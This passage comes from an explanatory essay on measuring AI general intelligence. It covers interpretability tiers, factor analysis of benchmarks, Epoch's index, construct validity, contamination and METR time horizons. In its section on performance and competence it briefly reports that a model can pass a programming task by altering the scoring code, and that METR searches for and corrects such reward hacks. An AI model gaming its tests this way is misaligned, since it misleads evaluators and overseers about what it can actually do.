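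**State-of-the-world understanding.** It isn't part of the meaning of "Golden Gate Bridge" that the bridge opened in 1937. To know this, a model has to connect two features that could have been unconnected. Beckmann and Queloz explain how the weights in one layer could do it. When the bridge feature is active, the layer might add the following to the model's activity:

0.9 × "San Francisco" + 1.0 × "completed in 1937" + 0.8 × "designed by Joseph Strauss"

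The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how one feature can bring up several facts at once. These facts stay the same from one input to the next. A model can keep track of facts that change, such as which pieces are on a game board, only by updating an internal record as it reads. Beckmann and Queloz's main evidence that models can do this comes from a small model trained on Othello moves.

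A model with **principled understanding** no longer needs to store each fact, because it can work the facts out. The clearest example is addition on a loop of 113 numbers, like addition on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. On the loop, 55 + 71 is 126 − 113, or 13. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, so a model could easily store them all.

Researchers trained a small model on some of the sums. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, which suggests it had memorised its training examples. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its score on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. By then, it had learned a circuit that represents the numbers as rotations around a circle and adds the angles.

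The experiment illustrates Block's argument on a small scale with a real model. The model gave the same answers to the training sums before and after it began producing them in a different way. Unlike Block's machine, however, the memorising model was easy to detect by testing it on new sums.

Not every circuit reaches the third tier. Many models have a circuit that completes repeated sequences. If "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier in a text, the circuit makes "Jordan" more likely after the next "Michael". It works for any name, and even for random tokens, but Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as principled understanding because it doesn't connect any facts.

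### Why the tiers don't place whole models

Beckmann and Queloz grade the mechanism that handles a particular task, not language models as a class, because a single model can work at several tiers of the scale, and below the lowest. It may retrieve one answer from memory, reach another by a crude shortcut and calculate a third.

These mechanisms often run at the same time, and a model that has a mechanism for the right answer may still give the wrong one. In studies of how models handle logical arguments, researchers found a circuit that correctly follows an argument's form. But when the premises are implausible, as in "All apples are vegetations", other mechanisms that respond to the content can outweigh this circuit, making the model less likely to accept a valid argument.

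Reaching a high tier on one task does not imply a high level of general intelligence. The loop-addition model has one layer and can only add numbers on a loop, but it reaches the top tier at that task. A commercial model with extensive medical knowledge might answer a medical question from memory and stay below the first tier on that question. To place a whole model, we would need to know which mechanisms it uses across a wide range of tasks and how much each task should count. Beckmann and Queloz don't offer a rule for this.

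Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish between crystallised understanding, which a model acquires in training, and fluid understanding, which it would need in order to find a new principle while working on a problem. The addition circuit is crystallised, since it stays fixed once training ends. They treat the ARC puzzles as the main test of fluid understanding, and they wrote that language models typically found such tasks harder than people do. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have made that claim about performance out of date. But the results don't establish principled understanding on this scale, because researchers would have to find the mechanism that Astra used to work out the rules.

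How a model produces its answers matters to anyone who relies on it. Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can override their shortcuts and look for fewer, more general principles, which is part of why we trust someone who understands a subject to handle a new case. A language model's long run of correct answers may come from a general principle or from many shortcuts that happened to suit the questions. A user who sees only the answers can't tell which, and the shortcuts are more likely to fail when the questions change.

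## The view that intelligence has no single scale

Beckmann and Queloz grade the mechanism behind each task separately, so a single model can receive many grades but no overall level. Some researchers go further. They think people and machines are each good at some things and bad at others, and that no fact settles which of two such systems is more intelligent. The main evidence against this view is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as if a single general ability lay behind the results.

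### Whether people are general

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that evolution made people very good at what our ancestors needed, such as moving around and planning, and left us poor at much else. They think our intelligence feels general to us because we can't perceive our blind spots. Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest chess player of all time, but it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. On this account, people are bad at chess, and Carlsen is good at it only by human standards.

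They also think the usual definitions are circular. Someone who calls human intelligence general may mean that an educated adult can plan, move, see and imagine, or that people can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Either way, the list of tasks comes from what people do, so people cover it. A list based on what bats do would include echolocation, and humans would look narrow by comparison.

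The charge of circularity is only partly fair. Chen and colleagues openly measure machines against people, and a scale can do that without implying that people are good at every possible task. People call a doctor a general practitioner even if she can't repair a car. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that the word "general" matters when it names the goal of a whole field, because it encourages developers to imitate people and neglect useful tasks that people can't do. That is a good reason to choose a different goal, but researchers can still compare a model with people.

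LeCun's view had already drawn a public reply in December 2025. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wrote on social media that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, covers every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis's general intelligence requires only the capacity to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains have this capacity, much as a Turing machine does. (A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory.)

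Goldfeder and colleagues deny that people have either kind. They write that even if brains could learn anything in principle, real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. For example, a rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of 40 yes-or-no facts has to cover 2^40 cases, or about 1.1 trillion. Most such rules have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise every case, which no one could do.

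Patternless rules make up nearly all possible problems but almost none of the ones people care about, so failing at them doesn't show that a mind is narrow. Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet. With unlimited time and memory, an old laptop could run any program, including any learning program, so it would count as general too. It would be more useful to know how many of the problems worth solving a person could learn to solve in a lifetime, but neither argument establishes that.

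### Speed of adaptation as the target

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system with this intelligence can adapt to outdo people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks beyond human ability. Their proposed measure is how quickly the system acquires new skills, because the list of possible skills is endless and can't be tested one by one. The proposal is close to Chollet's definition, but it drops human performance as the benchmark.

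Learning speed doesn't produce a single scale either, because which system learns faster can depend on the task. Suppose one system needs 1 hour to learn a new board game and 10 to learn a new language, while another needs 5 and 4. The second is faster in total, with 9 hours to the first's 11. But if games count double, the first is faster, with 12 hours to the second's 14. Someone has to decide how much each task counts. Goldfeder and colleagues mention economic value and agreement within society as ways to decide, but leave the choice open.

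They also expect specialised systems to outperform general ones. Training one system on several tasks can make it worse at each if the tasks compete for the same weights, so they would not use the same AI to predict how proteins fold and to fold laundry. They point out that some large models already send each input to a specialised subset of their weights. However, a system that contains many specialists and picks the right one looks general to a user, and it could do well on any of the scales that ignore mechanism.

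### Why an uneven profile has no natural rank

The stronger argument against a single scale relies only on arithmetic. Suppose system A scores 90 and 40 on two abilities, and system B scores 60 and 65.

- **With equal weights**, A is ahead, at 65 to 62.5.
- **With weights of 0.4 and 0.6**, B is ahead, at 63 to 60.

A leads if the first ability counts for more than about 45% of the total, and B leads if it counts for less. The right weights depend on what we want the system for, so we can't find them by studying the scores more carefully. The rules for turning a profile into a level also depend on that purpose.

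The problem arises only when each system outscores the other on at least one ability. A system that scored 95 and 70 would beat both A and B under any weights. In *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead.

The more abilities we compare, the less often one system beats another on all of them. If ten abilities were unrelated, one of two systems would win on all ten in only 1 of 512 comparisons, since 2 × (1/2)^10 = 1/512. Such wins should be much more common if the abilities tend to rise together. How well a single scale works therefore depends partly on whether they do, which is an empirical question.

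### An index of jaggedness

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also calls current capabilities "jagged". In their 2026 paper on the subject, Morris and colleagues propose a way to measure jaggedness. Their index is the standard deviation of a model's capped *z*-scores against people:

*J* = √( Σ(*z* − *z̄*)² / *N* )

Here *z̄* is the model's mean *z*-score and *N* is the number of tasks. With only two tasks, *J* is half the gap between the two *z*-scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's *z*-scores for mathematics and visual puzzles were 1.99 and −1.02, so its *J* was 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's were 2.29 and 0.47, so its *J* was lower, at 0.91.

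A low *J* doesn't mean that a model is good, because a model that fell equally far below people on every task would have a *J* of 0. *J* also doesn't identify a model's strengths, since swapping Gemini 2.5 Pro's two scores would leave its *J* unchanged. For these reasons, Morris and colleagues recommend publishing the full profile too.

They don't reject levels, but they would report the floor of a model's general capability together with the spikes above it, because a spike can matter long before the floor reaches AGI. For example, a model that is weak elsewhere could still speed up AI research if it had a spike in coding. They also suggest that jagged systems are more likely to complement workers, whose skills fill the gaps, while a smooth system might replace many workers at once when it became cheap enough. They offer no data for this hypothesis.

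Individual people are uneven too, so Morris and colleagues compare models with the average of a group of people. They count a model as jagged only where its pattern of abilities differs from the human one, so the index measures how unlike people the model is. They expect jaggedness to last, but accept that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself the abilities it lacks.

### How factor analysis works

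In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying quantities that could account for such a pattern. With a single factor, a person's score on a test is

score = *λ* × *g* + *e*

where *g* is the person's standing on the general factor, *λ* (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on it, and *e* is everything else that affects the score. If we put all the scores on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 have a correlation of 0.64, and the factor accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variance (the spread of scores) on each. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most variance. It then finds the best second sum that is uncorrelated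 with the first, and so on.

To apply these methods to AI, researchers treat each model as a person and each benchmark as a test, then report how much of the variance the first factor or component explains. This percentage depends on the number of tests. If every pair of *k* tests has a correlation of *r*, the first component explains (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variance. When *r* is 0.5, it explains 60% with five tests but only 51% with 39, even though the tests are equally correlated in both cases.

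### Whether models' abilities rise together

The early studies disagreed about how many factors underlie models' scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which correspond to reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found one dominant general factor, which explained 66% of the variance. The correlations between its tests were all positive, with a mean of 0.73. In people, the general factor explains about 40 to 50% of the variance, and the mean correlation is about 0.45 to 0.50.

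Models may have a stronger general factor than people partly because of the tests. Ilić and Gignac used very long tests, which give steadier scores, and covered a narrower range of abilities, with nothing on spatial ability. They had predicted four narrower abilities below the general one, but that analysis produced impossible results (negative variances), so they fitted another with a single narrower factor for knowledge and reading. The strong correlations are solid evidence that abilities rise together, but the factor structure is less certain because they chose it after seeing the data. They called the main factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflected intelligence or only achievement.

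Even when abilities have a correlation of 0.73, two models will often each be better at some of them. If every pair of ten abilities had that correlation and scores followed a bell curve, one of two randomly chosen models would win on all ten about 38% of the time, compared with once in 512 if the abilities were uncorrelated. In the other 62% of comparisons, the ranking could depend on how much weight each ability is given.

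*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports one large factor, which explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. The paper treats this as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. If so, adding another similar benchmark would make the case for generality look stronger without testing anything new.

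### Epoch's capabilities index

The research organisation Epoch AI uses this common ranking to build a single scale. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and can compare models released years apart even if they never took the same test. In simplified form, the index assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. A model scores 50% when the two are equal. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. The hard benchmark must then be one unit more difficult. If a new model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, its capability is one unit above the old model's, and we would expect it to score 73% on the easy benchmark without having to run the test.

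Epoch fixes the zero point and the unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The result is an interval scale only if one number, *C*, captures how a model performs across the benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what that number leaves out. When the index had 39 benchmarks, the first component captured about half the variance, with positive and fairly even weights on benchmarks of science, coding and mathematics. The second component was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at computer use and other long tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

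Epoch suspects that this second component reflects what Anthropic chose to work on. The analysis covers models from 2024 and 2025, so the weakness in mathematics may have since disappeared. It also filled in many missing scores using those of similar models, which could have affected the smaller components. Still, the result suggests that a company can improve some abilities more than others by investing in them.

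### What a factor across models can't show

These studies compare models with one another, and a strong factor can appear even if no single ability exists inside any of them. For example, a company could sell three products, each with one program for mathematics and a separate one for translation. The more the company spends on a product, the better both of its programs are.

| Product | Mathematics | Translation |
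|---|---|---|
| Small budget | 30 | 20 |
| Medium budget | 60 | 50 |
| Large budget | 90 | 80 |

The correlation between the two scores is 1, and a single general factor, which in this example is the budget, explains all the variance. Yet the two programs have nothing in common, and deleting one would leave the other working perfectly.

For language models, the budget corresponds mainly to training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Companies also use similar methods and overlapping collections of text. Epoch AI warns that general capabilities correlate strongly with compute and release date, so the range of models in a sample affects the correlations between abilities. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a sample that mixes them will make every pair of abilities look closely related.

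Ilić and Gignac found that a model's number of weights correlated at 0.54 with its general factor score, so size accounted for about 29% of the variance in those scores. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used a larger sample of 4,395 models on 19 tasks and found that controlling for the number of weights lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in such studies appears to be a proxy for scale. The drop is smaller than that conclusion suggests, but the number of weights is only a rough measure of scale because it leaves out how much text a model trained on.

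*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a similar check for release date. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance, and it still explained 77% after an adjustment for general improvement over time. So the pattern doesn't come only from new models beating old ones. However, this adjustment doesn't account for training budgets, which can be very different for two models released on the same day.

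The paper also argues that models have been specialising since late 2024. Across four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. But the second group contains only four models, which the paper acknowledges is too few to confirm a change.

Its other evidence comes from subtracting the first component, after which seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this apparent trade-off between abilities follows from the calculation. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so each model's five leftover scores must add up to almost zero. If one is above zero, the others must average below zero, which pushes the average correlation towards −1/4. The correlations that stayed positive are more interesting, including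 those between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and between school arithmetic and coding. These may reflect real groups of related abilities, though the sample was only 19 models.

Psychologists have similarly argued over whether a general factor in human intelligence is a real capacity in the brain or a convenient summary of many separate ones. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can arise if each test draws on a large, overlapping sample of small abilities. Two tests that share some of these abilities will be correlated even if no ability is common to all the tests.

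Epoch AI describes the two possibilities for AI as "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, improving one underlying ability improves all the others. In the contingent case, developers have to improve each ability separately, and do so because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. Epoch finds some support for each. Early language models beat specialised systems at many language tasks after training mostly on ordinary web text, which supports the deep case. Developers now spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which supports the contingent case, unless that training also improves other skills.

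A direct test would be to train a model further on one ability and see which others improve. If extra practice at mathematics also made the model better at law and planning, the deep case would be right. Epoch suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether models' scores on it follow the general ranking. But it is hard to know what would be unusual for a model, because outsiders rarely know what it was trained on.

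### Ranking models and comparing them with people

Even a very strong factor among models would not show that they have a human-like balance of abilities. If every model's score on visual puzzles dropped by 30 points, the gaps between models would stay the same, and so would every correlation. But all the models would be much worse at visual puzzles relative to people. The factor studies therefore can't refute the claim that models are jagged, because Morris and colleagues measure jaggedness against people.

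For years, many models scored poorly on the early ARC puzzles, which most people found easy, and well on graduate-level science questions, where most people could do little better than guess. One number per system can't reproduce both results, because whichever had the higher number, the model or the average person, would be expected to do better on both tests.

A single scale is a reasonable way to compare language models, especially when they are far apart in size or release date. It works less well for two leading models released in the same month, because each is more likely to be better than the other at some tasks. It can also be badly misleading about how a model compares with people. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that a list of human tasks is only one of the lists that could be chosen, but they overstate the case if they mean that current models' abilities are unrelated to one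 another.

One alternative is to define the separate scales before looking at the scores. In 2025 work cited by Morris and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues rated each test question on 18 scales, covering demands such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of particular fields. They defined a model's ability on a scale as roughly the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time, and measured 15 language models this way.

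These scales have an advantage over factors because a question's difficulty rating depends on the question, not on which models take the test. Factors can change whenever researchers add models to the sample, which probably helps explain why the 2023 studies found different numbers of factors. But someone still has to choose the 18 scales, and a reader who wants to know which of two models is more intelligent has to decide how much each scale counts.

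## Whether a test score means the same for a model as for a person

Whichever scales we choose, the scores come from tests, many of them written for people. When someone passes a medical licensing exam, we expect her to know a good deal of medicine that the exam left out, to notice when a patient's story is inconsistent, and to remember next week what she learned today. The exam checks few of these things directly, but we can infer them from a pass because people who pass tend to have these other abilities too.

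A model that passes an exam may not have the same other abilities as a person who passes it. Chen and colleagues infer general intelligence from what models do, and this inference requires a link between performance on tested tasks and performance on the many untested ones. Their critics doubt that link. Its strength in models is partly an empirical question.

### Construct validity

In psychology, a construct is an ability that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. A test has construct validity to the degree that its scores are good evidence about that ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into three parts. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one.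 A good score could mislead if the problems need little reasoning, or if a model can reach the right number by a wrong method.

One way to check validity is to compare tests with one another. As Kearns explains, tests of mathematical reasoning should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of something else (discriminant validity). Language models pass the first check more easily than the second, because their scores on different abilities tend to rise together. If a mathematics test agreed as well with a law test as with another mathematics test, its scores would not show that it measured mathematics in particular. Still, some scores do differ between subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 170 on a mathematics version of Epoch's index and 164 on a software version, below the 167 that Anthropic's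 Claude Fable 5.1 has on the software version.

Bean and colleagues also examined how carefully researchers build benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and selected 445 that introduced a new language-model benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Twenty-nine experts then answered the same questions about each paper.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
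|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence that it measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Requires a strict output format, such as JSON | 21.1% |
| Uses statistical tests or margins of error to compare results | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Contested terms such as "harmlessness" accounted for 47.8% of the definitions. Two reviewers independently read each of 46 papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024, before the tests that people cite for Astra.

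These counts mean that readers often have to take a benchmark's validity on trust. They don't mean that half of all benchmarks fail, since a benchmark without evidence of validity may still be valid. Taking validity on trust is riskier with models than with people, as one of the review's examples shows. The AIME mathematics competition bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A teenager who solves them could also handle awkward numbers, given a little more time. Bean and colleagues point out that language models struggled with larger numbers, so a good AIME score would not have predicted how well they handled those numbers.

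### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that a few questions are usually enough to test a person because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake. The paper calls a minimal set of such questions a keystone. A person who answers all of them correctly must have understood the concept, because none of the usual human misunderstandings would produce those answers.

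A model might misunderstand a concept in a way that no person does, and so answer the keystone questions correctly but other questions about the concept wrongly. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. The paper proves that a human exam is valid for models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways that people do. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the exam would also work if its questions happened to catch the misunderstandings that only models have.

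To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models had to define each concept, and the definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, in three ways:

- **Classifying:** deciding whether an example fits the concept. The potemkin rate was 0.55.
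- **Generating:** producing an example that meets certain conditions. The rate was 0.40.
- **Editing:** changing an example so that it fits, or no longer fits. The rate was also 0.40.

The rate for generating and editing is the share of wrong answers. For classifying, where random guessing would be right half the time, the paper doubles that share, so a rate of 0.55 means that about 27% of answers were wrong. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that didn't follow it, and then recognised that the words didn't rhyme.

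A second experiment asked models to produce an example of a concept and, in a separate conversation, to judge whether the example fit. GPT-4o scored 0.64 for inconsistency, where 1 is no better than guessing. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before they answer, scored 0.03 and 0.04. Despite its consistency, DeepSeek-R1 misapplied concepts about as often as the other models.

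These results call for some caution. Students also recite definitions that they can't apply, so a definition may be a poor keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter keystone, which required correct classifications as well as the definition, and found that performance on further questions was only modestly better. They also considered whether the tasks were too hard, and responded with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. But some of the questions call for judgement, such as whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias. Giving the same questions to people who had defined the concepts correctly would have been a better check.

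The paper's automated test, in which a model writes questions, answers them and grades its own answers, has a similar problem. In the paper's example, Claude correctly worked out that the great-grandchildren of two brothers are third cousins, then rejected its own answer. Many people who know what a second cousin is would also get confused working this out.

The study covers models released by early 2025, so its error rates can't be assumed to apply to Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The argument about exams doesn't depend on those rates. Anyone who uses a human exam to test a model still needs to check that the exam would catch the model's mistakes, and to check again for each new model.

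### Questions the model has seen before

An exam also loses its value if the candidate has seen the answers. Researchers call a test contaminated when its questions or their solutions get into a model's training text.

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of AI programming. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The model has to change the project's code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. The original fixes are public, so a developer who collects code from the internet to train a model may also collect the solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), the reasons were that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

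Those two faults push the score in opposite directions. Suppose a model can really solve 60% of such problems, but it has memorised the fixes for 100 of the 500. It gets those 100 right and solves 240 of the other 400, for a score of 68%. If the tests also wrongly reject a tenth of the solutions it worked out itself, it loses 24 of the 240 and scores 63%. That is close to its true ability of 60%, even though a fifth of the benchmark measures only memory. The memorised fixes still pass, because the testers made sure that the original fixes would, so faulty tests favour a model that remembers a fix over one that solves the problem in its own way.

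Burnell and colleagues recommend private tests for this reason, and add that seeing the *strategy* for a question, not just the answer, can spoil a test. Even when the questions are private, a developer can still train a model on thousands of similar ones, as ARC Prize suspects happened with its early puzzles.

Unsolved problems are a better safeguard, provided they really are unsolved. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026; "GPT-6 is already so strong, so why won't we call it AGI?") describes two OpenAI announcements. In October 2025 one of the company's vice-presidents wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open mathematical problems. The mathematician who kept the list pointed out that the model had found solutions already in print, and OpenAI deleted the post. In August 2026 the company announced that an internal model had solved ten more, one of them open since 1999, and this time it published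 249 pages of argument with proofs that a computer could check.

A model can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist, so contamination can't explain results like these. They are less useful for placing models on a scale, because we hear about the problems a model solved and seldom about those it tried and failed to solve, so there is no success rate to compare with anyone else's. Mathematics is also unusual in that a computer can check the answer.

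### Time horizons and the reliability they assume

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, reports its results in units of human time. The method, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, has three steps. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The model attempts the same tasks, six times each. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs:

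chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the human time and *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. This horizon measures how hard the tasks are. A model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. It put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, the latter as quoted from its report in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two numbers determine the curve, with *k* at about 0.81, so we can work out what it implies for stricter standards.

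| Required success rate | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | About 9 minutes |
| 99% | About 30 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

The gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons was wider for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR first estimated them at 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes. According to METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by November the best public models had a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. Their 80% horizon would be about 5 hours if their reliability falls with task length as GPT-5's did, or about 2 hours if it falls as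 Opus 4.6's did.

Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is 3.8 doublings longer than its 80% horizon. Kinniment and colleagues report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, so at that pace the choice of standard makes as much difference as nearly 14 months of AI development. DeepMind's levels compare a model's skill with percentiles of people, but they don't fix how often it has to succeed at a given task. Two people could agree on every result and still place the model differently because one of them wants an assistant whose work she doesn't have to check.

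However, a 50% horizon can reflect a mix of tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A user who could tell in advance which tasks belonged to the first third would find GPT-5 very reliable on them.

The figures are also less precise than they look. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, after METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the number literally because the set had few tasks that long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by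 less than 10% under every assumption he tried, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal ratios of human time may also not be equal increases in difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that difficulty for models barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

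### From METR's tasks to other work

METR itself warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a day of anybody's job. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can score them. The people it times are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who knew the project would be faster. When METR graded models' work as a whole, and not only by automatic tests, the models did substantially worse.

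The November report added tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Yet Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation, and were improving on the tasks that are hard to score. Developers can train a model by trial and error wherever a computer can check the answer, which probably explains much of the difference. A person who programs that well has usually also gained some judgement about which programs are worth writing, and exams for people rely on links of this kind.

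*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside the companies. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Given METR's own warnings, it is believable that the benchmark-based horizons are longer, but the multiples are unreliable. Naam estimated the benchmark-based horizons from Epoch's index, and employees may give a model tasks that nobody could finish as stated.

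### Performance and competence

Competence is what a system can do, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. Tests record only performance, and Millière and Buckner argue that failures, like successes, can mislead us about competence.

A model that solves 80% of a set of logic problems but formats only 75% of its answers correctly will score 60% if the two are unrelated, and a reader will underestimate its ability at logic. Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting separately and allowing retries. Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3 came from a harness that discarded its reasoning between moves. METR adjusts its software for each new model to remove what it calls spurious failures, and checks that the model had enough computing budget to finish.

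A model can also succeed without the ability being tested, by remembering the answer or exploiting a flaw in the test. In a programming task, for instance, it might alter the scoring code. METR searches its results for such "reward hacks", has several people review the suspicious ones, and changes the scores where necessary.

Someone who corrects for only one kind of error can defend almost any placement. A person who blames every failure on formatting and accepts every success as real will never have reason to lower the model's level, and a sceptic who explains away every success will never have reason to raise it. METR's practice of looking for both kinds of error before it publishes a figure is a reasonable safeguard.

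Even an impartial tester has to decide which failures are unrelated to the ability being tested. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did so well that METR couldn't set an upper limit on its ability, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. A tester measuring programming knowledge should treat these misreadings as noise and reword the instructions. But the misreadings should count if the claim is that the model can replace a programmer, because real instructions are often subtle and nobody rewords them.

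### Human exams have the same flaws

Defenders of test-based placements can reply that these problems also affect people. People cram from past papers, freeze in exams and learn definitions by heart. Burnell and colleagues note that a task's format can artificially raise or lower scores for people as well as for AI. We still credit people with intelligence, and it would be unfair to hold models to a standard that no human exam meets.

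The reply is right that human exams have flaws, and it shows that a test needn't be perfect. But a flawed human exam can still be useful because examiners know a lot about the people who take it. Schools and employers have seen how earlier candidates turned out, and next year's candidates will be much like them. A new model may come from different data and different training methods, so a score may not predict the same things about Astra as it did about GPT-5. Human exams also leave out precautions that people don't need. Bean and colleagues observe that an exam rarely asks the same question in several wordings, though small changes of wording can alter a model's answer.

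Researchers can follow up on models as employers follow up on people. Hong (2026) did so on a small scale in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, giving six models real tasks from her own organisation, Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its own capabilities index. Epoch's employees are a highly selected group, so a model could fall short of them and still do better than most people would. But an employer who had chosen a model by its index score alone, as one might hire a graduate by her grades, would have expected too much.

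## What has been found inside language models

Scores alone do not show how a model got its answers. Researchers have investigated this by reading and changing models' internal activity. Some experiments have found organised records and compact procedures, which people cite as evidence of real competence. Others have found collections of rough rules that together give mostly right answers. The best-known experiments date from 2022 to 2025, and most used models far smaller than those people now call AGI.

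### The board inside Othello-GPT

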